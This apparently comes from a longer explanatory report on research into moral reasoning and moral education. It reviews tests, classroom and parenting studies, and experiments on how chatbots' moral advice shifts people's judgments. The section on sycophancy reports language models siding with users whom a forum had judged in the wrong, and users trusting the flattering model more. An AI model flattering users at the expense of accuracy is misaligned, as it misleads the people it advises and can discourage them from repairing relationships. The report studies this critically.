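The first choice earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, which makes 10 points per story and 60 for the whole test of six stories. The usual score, P, is the share of those points that go to "principled" considerations, meaning ones from Kohlberg's stages 5 and 6:

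P = 100 × (points given to principled considerations) ÷ 60

A student who ranks a principled consideration first and another one third in every story gets 6 points out of 10 each time, so P is 60. Rest's averages, from thousands of people, are 22 for junior high school students, 32 for senior high school students, 42 for college students and 65 for doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science. The doctoral students' high average could be good evidence that the test works, or it could reflect their having read the same books as the test's author.

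The test is fairly stable, with scores two weeks apart correlating at 0.81. P also correlates at 0.68 with Kohlberg's interview. But test-takers only have to recognize a good reason, which is easier than thinking of one. P also correlates with political attitudes, at −0.60 with a scale of law-and-order attitudes and at 0.63 with a scale of libertarian ones. Rest counted these figures in the test's favour. But in 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues found that conservative students scored higher when they answered as they thought a left-wing radical would. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning after an ethics course could therefore come from students learning which answers their teachers respect.

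Lind's Moral Competence Test tries to measure the quality of people's reasoning separately from the side they take. Participants read about two decisions, one of them a doctor's decision to help a dying patient die. For each decision, they say whether they agree with it, then rate six arguments for it and six against, with one argument on each side from each of Kohlberg's stages. The score, C, is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that the arguments' stage accounts for. A participant who agrees with the doctor, accepts every argument for his decision and rejects every argument against it gets a C of 0, because the quality of the arguments made no difference to her ratings. Her score goes up if she rates a good argument against the decision above a bad one for it.

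Of the standard tests, this one seems closest to measuring moral reflection, since people have to give credit to the other side. But they don't have to come up with the arguments themselves. Someone who consistently preferred the crudest arguments on both sides would also score high, though hardly anyone does that.

Other researchers have people write or talk, and count the reasons they give. This shows what people can produce unaided, but three weak reasons score higher than one good one. What Ruth learned would also be hard to measure with any of these methods. She had learned something important when she lost her rule about promises, but she hadn't yet found another, and her scores might well have stayed the same.

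### From Blatt's classes to 55 studies

According to Crain's textbook, more than half of the pupils in Blatt's first study moved up a full stage in twelve weeks, a change that usually takes years. In replications, pupils gained about a third of a stage or less, but still more than pupils who didn't have the discussions. Crain adds that the pupils who found Blatt's discussions most interesting changed the most. Perhaps people have to care about a dilemma to learn from it, or perhaps the interested pupils would have developed anyway.

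Two American dissertations from the same period, which Swartzendruber reviews, show how ambiguous the evidence was. Boyd held intensive dilemma discussions in two small college classes. The classes advanced by a fifth and a third of a stage in three months, but neither gain was statistically significant. Panowitsch compared 73 students taking ethics with 28 taking logic. The ethics students' P scores rose from 41 to 46, while the logic students gained less than a point. But the students had picked their own courses, and those who chose ethics may have been readier to change their moral reasoning.

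Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma's *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985) pooled 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test with adults and with students from junior high school upwards. Dilemma discussion had the largest effect, about 0.4 standard deviations. A standard deviation of the test's P score is roughly 15 points, so that is about six points, or a little over half the gap between senior high school and college students. Psychological development programmes, which rely more on experience and self-examination than on argument, did nearly as well. Courses in the humanities and social studies had an effect of only about 0.1 standard deviations. Programmes of three to twelve weeks worked best, and adults of 24 and over gained more than younger people.

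This is decent evidence that dilemma discussion affects P in a way that an ordinary humanities course doesn't. It is less convincing because one of the three authors designed the test and the studies didn't use other measures as well. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's questions. The development programmes' strong results suggest that people can improve their scores without much cross-examination.

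Kruger (1992), in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*, describes two smaller experiments from the 1970s that compared kinds of discussion. Maitland and Goldman found that people's reasoning developed more when they had to reach agreement as a group than when they talked without a goal or considered the dilemmas alone. Arbuthnot found that pairs who argued their way to a consensus changed more than people who only listened to moral arguments. Taking an active part evidently helps, but answering questions is only one way to do that, and possibly not the best.

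### Parents who ask and parents who lecture

Parents naturally differ in how they question their children about right and wrong, and Lawrence Walker and J. H. Taylor used these differences in a study published in 1991. They recorded 63 families discussing moral dilemmas and tested the children's moral reasoning again two years later. The children who had advanced most had parents who asked for their opinions, paraphrased them and checked that they had understood. Children whose parents lectured them advanced less.

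*Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions* (Gasser, Preisig and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Walker that followed children for four years and had similar findings. Discussions with parents and friends were effective when the parent or friend encouraged and acknowledged the child's reasoning instead of criticizing it.

In *Parenting Style and the Development of Moral Reasoning* (1999), Walker and Karl Hennig bring together the results of two such studies. The effective parents drew out the child's reasoning with probing questions, while the ineffective ones were opinionated, hostile, critical, interfering, defensive and rigid. Walker and Hennig recommend "supportive Socratic dialogue", in a passage that the blog post *Is Socrates a Good Parenting Coach?* (2016) quotes at length.

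That long list of faults makes the comparison hard to interpret. Parents who asked questions were also kinder, and children may reason better with kind parents whatever the parents ask. According to the same passage, the effective parents also offered more advanced moral reasoning of their own, which a strict Socratic questioner wouldn't do. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since probing questions are much easier to ask a child who tends to give interesting answers.

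Berkowitz reports that children's moral reasoning developed faster when researchers trained their parents to discuss moral issues more openly. This makes it more likely that the parents' style has some effect, though open discussion involves much more than asking questions.

### The child who asks

Kruger recruited 48 girls, with an average age of eight and a half, from Girl Scout troops in Atlanta. Unlike Walker, who let families choose their own way of talking, she randomly assigned half the girls to talk with their mothers and half with a friend of the same age. Each pair discussed two stories about fair sharing until they agreed on the best solution, with no experimenter in the room. Kruger interviewed the girls alone before and after the discussions and scored their reasons on a scale with ten points between levels.

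The two groups started with similar average scores, 32.8 for girls who talked with friends and 32.0 for girls who talked with their mothers. Afterwards the averages were 35.3 and 32.5. The difference barely reached statistical significance and was less than a third of a level. But talking with a friend for about half an hour helped at least as much as talking with a mother, who had thirty years' more moral experience.

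Kruger also counted transacts, which are comments, questions and answers about someone's reasoning. Both groups of girls made about the same number, but of different kinds. The girls with friends volunteered comments on their partner's ideas in 12 percent of their turns, compared with 3 percent for the girls with mothers. Mothers asked about the child's ideas in 12 percent of their turns, compared with under 3 percent for friends, and the daughters mostly answered.

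Kruger calls this pattern the "Socratic style", and it had little correlation with the girls' final reasoning scores (−0.12 overall and 0.02 among the girls with mothers). The girls with mothers tended to score higher when both of them commented freely on each other's ideas (0.60). The girls with friends tended to score higher when they asked the questions and got the other girl to answer (0.34).

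If this is right, the person asking may benefit more than the person answering. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to improve people's reasoning by questioning them, but the evidence for it is weak. Kruger had only 24 pairs in each group, and she defined the styles after looking at which transacts went with high scores in the same data. She also measured the effect of a single conversation, whereas the parents in Walker's study had years with their children, and she says Socratic dialogue might do more over a longer period.

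The mothers' questions may not have been very Socratic either. In *Children's moral reasoning with peers and parents*, Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello found that mothers discussing moral questions with four- and six-year-olds almost always meant to teach them something. The results suggest that children take moral judgments from their mothers mostly as rulings, but treat those of other children as opinions they can argue with. A question like "Do you think that's fair?", which is open when a friend asks it, usually means no when a mother does.

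A brief training study by Li and Tomasello (2022) tested the effect of questions more directly. According to Gasser and colleagues' summary, asking children to justify their views and disagreeing with them each helped the children reason better about fair shares and punishment. At least one kind of question, a plain request for a reason, therefore seems to have helped, though the task was narrow and the benefit wasn't unique to questions.

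### Twelve teaching assistants

If questioning improves moral reasoning, better questioners should get better results. Swartzendruber is one of the few researchers to have tested this. He divided 144 psychology students at the University of New Hampshire into 24 discussion groups of six and assigned two groups to each of twelve undergraduate teaching assistants. In one kind of session, the assistant read out a moral dilemma and pressed students with prepared follow-up questions. One dilemma, from *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community run on behavioural psychology, was whether it would be just to replace the government with a board of planners if three quarters of the states voted to do so. In the other kind of session, students wrote their own questions about the reading and took turns leading a short discussion.

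Swartzendruber had planned to compare the two methods over a whole semester, but the dilemma groups went badly. Students who barely knew one another had to discuss sensitive subjects with an assistant who was still learning. When they talked at all, they talked mainly to the assistant. Halfway through, he had all the groups swap methods. The course recovered, but every group had now had both treatments, so he could only compare the order in which they had them.

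Groups that began with dilemmas gained 1.2 points in P score, and groups that began with their own questions gained 3.3, but the difference was not significant. In the groups that began with their own questions, the assistants' skill at asking probing questions correlated at 0.65 with their students' average gain. The correlation was not significant in the groups that began with dilemmas. Swartzendruber's explanation is that students who had spent six weeks discussing their own questions were comfortable enough with one another for a skilled questioner to bring their views into conflict, while students in the other groups were too nervous to benefit from skilled questioning.

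His explanation is sensible, but he thought of it after seeing the results, and he recommends caution. With only twelve groups, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. He also ranked the assistants himself, by watching them practise on one another in weekly meetings, because the colleague who was supposed to observe the real discussions kept having to fill in for absent assistants.

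The assistants' own P scores, which ranged from 45 to 75 among those he originally selected, were nearly uncorrelated with their students' gains (−0.09 and 0.06). A person may not need to be an especially advanced moral reasoner to ask good moral questions, though twelve assistants are too few to settle this.

### A year of arguing about books

In the best recent trial, run in Switzerland in the 2022–23 school year, Gasser and colleagues randomly assigned 41 classes of fourth- and fifth-graders (704 children) either to a programme of discussing children's books in small groups or to their normal language lessons. Teachers in the programme had two half-days of training and up to four sessions reviewing videos of their discussions with a coach. They learned to hand control to the children, ask for reasons, and play devil's advocate when a group moralized too quickly.

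The children began with nine short lessons on how to ask open questions, give reasons and challenge one another. Then most classes read three or four novels about children left out by a group. The programme took an average of 33 hours of teaching.

At the start, middle and end of the year, every child read a new story in which loyalty to friends conflicts with fairness. In one, a boy has promised to show a newcomer from abroad around at recess, but his friends want him for their soccer team. The children had ten minutes to write what he should do, then discussed the story in small groups with their teacher for about fifteen minutes.

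| Average per child | Normal lessons, start → end | Book discussions, start → end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In the group discussion* | | | |
| Questions to other children | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.03 → 0.67 | 8.62 |
| Reasons | 1.79 → 1.87 | 1.70 → 3.05 | 1.74 |
| Claims without a reason | 2.97 → 3.14 | 4.04 → 2.08 | 0.49 |
| Challenges | 0.05 → 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.63 | 4.53 |
| Building on someone's point | 0.69 → 1.15 | 1.03 → 4.38 | 3.68 |
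| *In the child's own essay* | | | |
| Moral justifications | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.36 → 0.68 | 1.67 |
| Justifications from loyalty or the group | 0.13 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.32 | No effect |

The ratio compares the two groups' proportional changes over the year, after adjusting for things like reading ability and which story the children had. Moral justifications, such as saying that the newcomer would be sad or that a promise is a promise, grew 1.67 times as much in the book classes as in the others. The ratio for questions, 8.62, is so large mainly because the children asked one another almost no questions at the start.

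Gasser and colleagues also graded each essay by whether it gave no justification, one kind, or both kinds. They call an answer "dual-domain" if it recognizes that loyalty and fairness both count. The odds of reaching a higher grade rose 2.05 times as much in the book classes. Most of the change was a drop in essays with no justification, from 62 to 35 percent in the book classes and from 60 to 50 percent in the normal classes. Dual-domain answers rose from 4 to 11 percent in the book classes and from 6 to 9 percent in the normal classes, so the odds figure doesn't mean that twice as many children weighed both sides.

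The programme taught many ten-year-olds to give a moral reason for their view, but few to weigh it against a competing one. Learning to give moral reasons is a real achievement. The children wrote the essays alone, before the discussion, so they had carried something over from the group. Their loyalty reasons did not increase, as they should have if the children had simply learned to write more.

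The children may instead have worked out what their teachers wanted to hear, since they had spent a year on novels about unfair exclusion and then read a story about unfair exclusion. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their scoring also counts a rise in moral justifications as progress because it shows children putting fairness ahead of loyalty. This part of the measure therefore favors one verdict, whereas Kohlberg's stages were supposed to be neutral between verdicts. Gasser and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance or test the children again later, and the comparison classes got no extra attention.

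The larger problem is that the trial tested questioning together with teacher training, coaching, lessons in argument, good books and a year of talking with other children. The teachers asked questions, but they had also learned to step back and let the children ask them. Nearly all the improvement in discussion came in the first half of the year, soon after the short lessons on how to argue, so those lessons may have helped the children as much as the questions did.

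### Two trials of Philosophy for Children

Philosophy for Children has had much larger trials in England, though they measured school attainment rather than moral reasoning. Gorard and colleagues ran the first in 48 primary schools. Over about a year, pupils in the schools that used the method gained roughly 0.12 standard deviations more in reading than the others and 0.10 more in maths, or about two extra months' progress in each. There was almost no difference in writing. Poorer pupils seemed to gain more. The result attracted a lot of attention because the method doesn't teach reading or maths. But the schools using it had started behind, so their pupils might have made some of that extra progress without it.

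A second trial, which Pippa Lord and colleagues reported in 2021, involved nearly two hundred schools. It found no gain in attainment or on two survey items about the pupils themselves. This trial deserves more weight because it was about four times as large as the first and tested the programme under more ordinary conditions. Adopting Philosophy for Children probably won't raise a school's reading scores.

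Neither trial provides much evidence about moral reasoning. A reading test doesn't measure how well a child can reason about whether it is fair to punish a whole class for what one pupil did, and a child could get much better at that without reading any faster. The first trial also used a test of general cognitive abilities, which is closer but contains no moral questions. Two survey items are too few to measure how anyone reasons, and many of the discussions aren't about moral questions. The second trial is good evidence against the claim that Lipman's method improves reading, but the case for the method didn't depend on that claim. Whether it improves moral reasoning remains largely untested at that scale.

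### Changing people's minds

All the studies so far measured the reasons people gave, whereas *Socratic Questionnaires*, by Nat Hansen, Kathryn Francis and Hamish Greening, looked at their verdicts. Philosophers often survey the public about imaginary cases, and critics often complain that people tick a box without thinking. Hansen and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which some participants gave their judgments in conversation, with a chance to reflect and revise their first answer, and others filled in an ordinary survey. The researchers found no consistent difference between the two groups' judgments.

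This fits both Lind's experience with votes and Haidt's doubts about reasons, but it doesn't show that conversation has no effect. Averages stay the same if as many people move from yes to no as from no to yes, and someone can keep the same verdict but find much better reasons for it. Hansen and colleagues still recommend conversation because, unlike a ticked box, it shows how people have understood a case.

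Open questioning seems to leave most verdicts roughly where they were, so people should be suspicious of any questioner who reliably changes minds in one direction. If a class begins evenly split on euthanasia and nearly everyone ends up on the teacher's side, the teacher has probably done more than ask questions.

### What people do afterwards

People who reason better don't necessarily behave better. Swartzendruber cites critics of Kohlberg who made this complaint in the 1970s, and a reply by Brown and Herrnstein, who agreed that moral reasoning affects behaviour but thought that other things matter at least as much, such as how much someone cares about doing what they believe is right. When Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American philosophers, the ethicists were more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but about as likely to have eaten it for dinner.

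In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to a class on the ethics of eating meat or one on giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article on its topic, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant. Later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group.

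The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Among purchases of $4.99 or more, the share containing meat fell from 52 percent before the class to 45 percent afterwards in the meat group, and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. This is unusually good evidence because the students weren't reporting on themselves and had no particular reason to connect their lunch with a philosophy course. A follow-up with 730 students found a similar drop.

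Questioning may have had very little effect on the result. Both groups had a discussion of the same length, so the experiment compares two topics and doesn't measure what discussion adds. The meat group had also read an article arguing for vegetarianism, which is nearly the opposite of letting students reach their own conclusions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know which part of the class made the difference.

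Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2020) got a comparable result at another American college with a talk of about fifty minutes on how meat affects the climate and people's health. Among students who heard it, the share of purchased meals that contained meat fell by about five percentage points. A teacher who only wants students to eat less meat can apparently just tell them why they should. Students who reach the same conclusion under questioning may understand it better or keep to it longer, but neither experiment compared a class whose teacher only asked questions with one whose teacher made the argument.

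## What happens to people's judgment when language models give moral answers?

Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister to a chatbot can get a verdict within seconds, usually with reasons. Researchers have begun to measure how such answers affect people's own judgment.

Asking AI for personal advice is already fairly common. In May 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet had used a language model for at least one of several personal purposes, which included advice on relationships and life choices but also entertainment and romantic chat. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reports that 31 percent of this group had used one for family issues and 26 percent to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, or about 8 and 7 percent of all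 online adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) similarly reports that one adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support.

### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested moral advice on a famous dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A stranger is standing on a bridge over the track, and pushing him off would stop the trolley but kill him. Most people think pushing him would be wrong.

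In May 2023, participants read a transcript in which someone asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had given the answers, sometimes recommending the sacrifice and sometimes opposing it when the wording of the question changed slightly. Some participants saw its argument along with the recommendation, and others saw only the recommendation. Some knew the advice came from ChatGPT, while others thought it came from a "moral advisor". The results cover the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice.

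| Share who thought pushing was right | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", no argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither removing the argument from the advice nor naming ChatGPT as its source made a detectable difference.

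Participants rated advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, but they didn't follow it more often. Among those who followed the advice, people who knew it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought the same words came from a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are unpleasant, that any advice offers a way out, and that people justify taking it afterwards. On this account, people who can't believe that ChatGPT is a moral authority persuade themselves that it made a good point. This is close to Haidt's account of moral reasoning, except that the verdict comes from advice rather than the person's own intuition.

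The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The dilemma already contains the main argument on each side, so someone who reads only "push him" can easily supply the reasoning. Because every participant received advice, we can't tell how far each recommendation moved people from what they would have thought anyway. Excluding participants who misremembered the advice may also have made its effect look larger. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, says more cautiously that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

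### A promise to an uncle

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday problems rather than trolley dilemmas, which few people ask chatbots about. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. British participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. In the first study, people who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than people who read generous advice, whether they thought a philosopher or an AI had written it.

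In the second study, 490 people first tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give half of them useless advice. When asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, for example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. The people who got useless advice rated AdviceAI as much less trustworthy than the others did. But when they later saw sensible-sounding advice from it about a moral problem, they moved toward that advice about as much as the others did.

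The third study had 663 participants, and AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. Some participants saw good reasons for the recommendation, some saw only a restatement of the facts, and the rest saw absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points toward selfishness, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way.

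Landes and colleagues conclude that people mostly *defer*, meaning they accept a verdict because the adviser gave it, as long as nothing looks obviously wrong. Participants who saw good reasons more often said the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers had moved no further. The effect was small, perhaps because people have firmer views about promises to relatives than about pushing strangers off bridges. Participants could also easily guess why someone might want an extra $100, so those given only a recommendation may have supplied reasons of their own. Still, if this result holds up, adding better arguments to a chatbot's answers won't be enough to make people reason better.

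Distrust doesn't seem to protect people much from being influenced either. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted *artificial moral advisors*, AI systems meant to help people with moral decisions, less than human advisers, but tended to move toward the systems' advice anyway.

### Twenty dilemmas and a retest

Participants in the trolley study couldn't argue with the advice, but in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people discussed dilemmas with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version gave *deontological* answers, based on the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other gave *utilitarian* answers, based on the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

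At the start, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the models, in about 49 exchanges each, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without help.

In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would produce a better outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm would do too little good to justify it, and both theories reject it. The scoring method, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski developed, assumes that people judge by outcomes with probability U. When they don't, they apply a rule against harm with probability D. The share of harms they reject should then be:

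- where the harm does too little good: R₁ = U + (1 − U) × D
- where the harm does more good: R₂ = (1 − U) × D

So U = R₁ − R₂ and D = R₂ ÷ (1 − U). Someone who rejects nine of the ten less useful harms and six of the ten useful ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Scoring U and D separately shows whether a person has come to care more about outcomes or less about rules, which a count of verdicts would not.

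| Average score, in standard deviations | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deontological model* | | | |
| Rules (D) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Outcomes (U) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| *Utilitarian model* | | | |
| Rules (D) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcomes (U) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised people's scores for its own theory by just over 0.8 standard deviations, and about three quarters of the rise remained two weeks later. The utilitarian model raised scores about as much as the other, although people say they trust AI less when it gives utilitarian advice, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. The change is twice the average effect of dilemma discussion on the Defining Issues Test, but it is a change in which considerations people favour and doesn't show that they reasoned better or worse.

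In a second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the models or judged them alone, then rated 11 policies that the models hadn't been set up to discuss. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological model strengthened people's attachment to rules, which lowered their willingness to vote for each policy by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The policies included abortion rights, a ban on most private guns and the torture of terrorists, so this wasn't a shift to the left or the right. The researchers think people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are. The utilitarian model had no comparable effect.

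Lyu and colleagues take the lasting change as evidence that people had internalized the arguments. But the retest used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have just remembered what they had decided. Also, 34 of the 160 people recruited did not complete all three rounds. The study had no group that discussed the dilemmas with a model that took no side. In Hansen and colleagues' experiments, conversation didn't consistently change people's verdicts, which suggests that people in such a group would have changed theirs much less.

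### Being told you were right

Ordinary chatbots have a more familiar bias toward the user's side. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models tested sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

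The forum's figure is zero only because of how the researchers chose the posts, and many individual readers would presumably have sided with the post's author too. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal *Science*, questioned the method. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers accepted that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

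The effects on users are easier to interpret. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One system prompt had the model treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had it treat them as the opposite (Cheng et al., 2025, in an earlier version of the paper).

People who talked to the approving model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they had been in the right. They were half a point less willing to repair the relationship by apologizing, making things better or changing their behaviour. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with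 50 percent of those who had read approving ones.

People also trusted the approving model more. In the live conversations, they rated its competence 8 percent higher, its integrity 9 percent higher, and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. Participants often called the approving models "objective" or "fair". A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make them more sycophantic without intending to.

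These figures compare approval with disapproval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a problem for a *Socratic assistant*, an artificial moral advisor that questions the user and leaves the verdict to them. A user who has behaved badly may take a polite question to mean they did nothing wrong.

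### A rival to "The Ethicist"

People can also like AI advice that wasn't written to flatter them. Christian Terwiesch, Gideon Nave and Lennart Meincke of the Wharton School had GPT-4 answer 20 questions from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist" in the style of its author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. A panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, who didn't know which answers were whose, found the AI's about as useful as Appiah's, Knowledge at Wharton reports. Members of the public preferred the AI's answer 59.6 percent of the time, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026).

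The researchers then asked nearly 650 other people about their preferences. Of those who hadn't seen any advice, 72 percent preferred to get it from a human. Among people who saw both answers with their sources, 53 percent preferred the human one, and without the sources the figure was 46 percent. The drop is a little misleading, because the first group was choosing an adviser and the others were comparing two answers. But much of people's reluctance to take advice from a model seems to come from expecting it to be worse than it is.

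Appiah himself suggested that the model is persuasive and that its advice reflects a "cultural average". If so, it should be a decent guide to wedding invitations but a poor one wherever the culture is wrong, as an average of American opinion in 1800 would have been on slavery. The Wharton study can't settle whether the advice was good, because it measured what people thought of it, and Cheng's participants also gave higher ratings to the model that flattered them.

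### Is a changed judgment a worse one?

None of this shows that moral answers from AI make people's judgment worse. People have always asked friends, priests and columnists what to do, and following good advice is usually reasonable. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. Many people have no wise friend available when they need advice, and their realistic alternative to AI may be no advice.

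Cheng's experiments can also support giving answers. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, and people who read disapproving advice were more likely to apologize. If the forum was right, a blunt answer improved their judgment in about a minute, without any questioning.

The other studies can't show that people's judgments got worse, because the questions they used have no agreed right answers. Serious philosophers defend both deontology and utilitarianism, so we would have to decide which theory is mistaken before calling the change in Lyu's participants harmful. The main problem in the trolley study was that ChatGPT had given opposite answers to the same question, so following it was little better than tossing a coin. A more consistent adviser would avoid that problem, so it is a weak objection to taking advice.

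A stronger objection is that deferring to a model can give people the right verdict without the understanding they need for the next case. If a chatbot had told Ruth to report Martin's theft from the hospice, she might have done the right thing without learning any more about how far a promise to a friend extends. But the hospice's patients would mainly care about getting the money back. How much understanding matters therefore depends on whether the aim is to solve this problem or to prepare someone for later ones.

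The number of people a model reaches also matters. A friend with odd views misleads a few people, but a popular model with a slight bias could shift the views of millions in the same direction. That would be a loss even if each of them got reasonable advice, because people who disagree are often the ones who notice a mistake.

### Do people lose the skill?

Many critics also worry that people who let a machine decide will become worse at deciding for themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this *moral deskilling* in 2015. On this view, moral judgment is partly a skill, and skills fade without practice. Myra Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations (quoted in Stanford, 2026).

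The worry is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it. Participants in the trolley experiment spent about five minutes on it, and Cheng's participants had a single conversation or read a single reply. Landes and colleagues don't know how long the effects they found last. Lyu's study ran for three weeks, but its scores don't measure how well people reason. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would need to test how well people handle new problems without help, before and after months of using a model for moral advice, and compare them with people who hadn't used one.

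The studies do support one step in the argument. If people accept an answer without weighing the reasons, they aren't practising moral reasoning at that moment, and people who feel sure they were right have little reason to practise apologizing. Whether they get less practice overall depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who would have asked their mother and done as she said isn't missing any. Discussing a problem with a model may even provide some practice. Lyu's participants each had about 49 exchanges about right and wrong, which is probably more than most adults have in a month, but nobody tested whether their moral reasoning had improved.

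## Why have philosophers proposed a machine that asks, and what do critics say?

If people tend to accept a machine's moral answers without weighing the reasons, one alternative is a machine that asks them for their own reasons. Philosophers proposed such a machine some years before chatbots could hold a decent conversation. The idea came out of a debate about whether drugs could make people morally better.

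### From oxytocin to software

*Moral enhancement* means improving people's moral capacities, such as their motives or reasoning. Parents, schools and churches have always tried to do this. Since the 2000s, philosophers have debated doing it biologically, for instance with oxytocin, a hormone that might make people more trusting. As Berber explains in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (2025), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think this is urgent because evolution gave us a morality suited to small groups, and we now have weapons of mass destruction.

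In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) reply that good feelings are only part of morality, since someone who trusts everybody will also trust a swindler. People also need to interpret their situation and have reasons for what they do. Lara and Deckers think software could help with that at less risk than a drug.

Lara and Deckers reject letting software make moral decisions, which they call *exhaustive enhancement*. Its most enthusiastic supporter, Eric Dietrich, wanted ethical robots to replace humanity. Lara and Deckers object that people don't agree on which moral theory such a machine should follow, and that if everyone obeyed it anyway, moral views would stop changing. For example, a machine built in the nineteenth century would still be enforcing that century's views on slavery and women.

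### An advisor with the user's own values

In 2018, Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini proposed an advisor that would apply the user's values instead of its designers'. They based it on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. This judge knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no personal interest or passion in the matter, is perfectly consistent, and is otherwise an ordinary person. Their advisor would imitate such a judge, but one with the user's moral outlook. A Catholic could choose a version that Catholic moral experts had designed. In their examples, which Berber quotes, the advisor would tell people who care about the environment where to throw an empty cup, and people who care about animals which eggs to buy.

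This would be useful for shopping. But Ruth, who had promised to keep quiet about Martin's theft from the hospice, would have told the advisor that promises to friends must always be kept. It would then have told her to stay silent, and she would have left with her rule unchanged.

Lara and Deckers object that the user doesn't have to understand how the advice follows from her values, so if the software stopped working, she would decide no better than before. They also argue that she has little reason to question her values once a reliable-looking machine has started acting on them. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, add that the advisor could become an echo chamber. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the advisor must refuse some principles, but deciding which ones means taking a moral position, which the design was supposed to avoid.

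Berber partly defends the advisor. People often don't know what a value involves until they see it in practice. Someone who says she cares about animals might learn that she should pay twice as much for eggs and give up most cheese, and then start to wonder how much she cares. This seems right for values that come up every week. But the advisor wouldn't have helped Ruth, because her rule fails in a case she hadn't met and so wouldn't have asked about.

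### What the Socratic assistant would ask

Lara and Deckers want the user to propose an answer first and then defend it in conversation. Their Socratic assistant would have six jobs. The questions to Ruth here are invented.

| Job | What the assistant would draw on | A question to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Check the facts | Scientific and other databases | You expect him to pay it back. What makes you think he can? |
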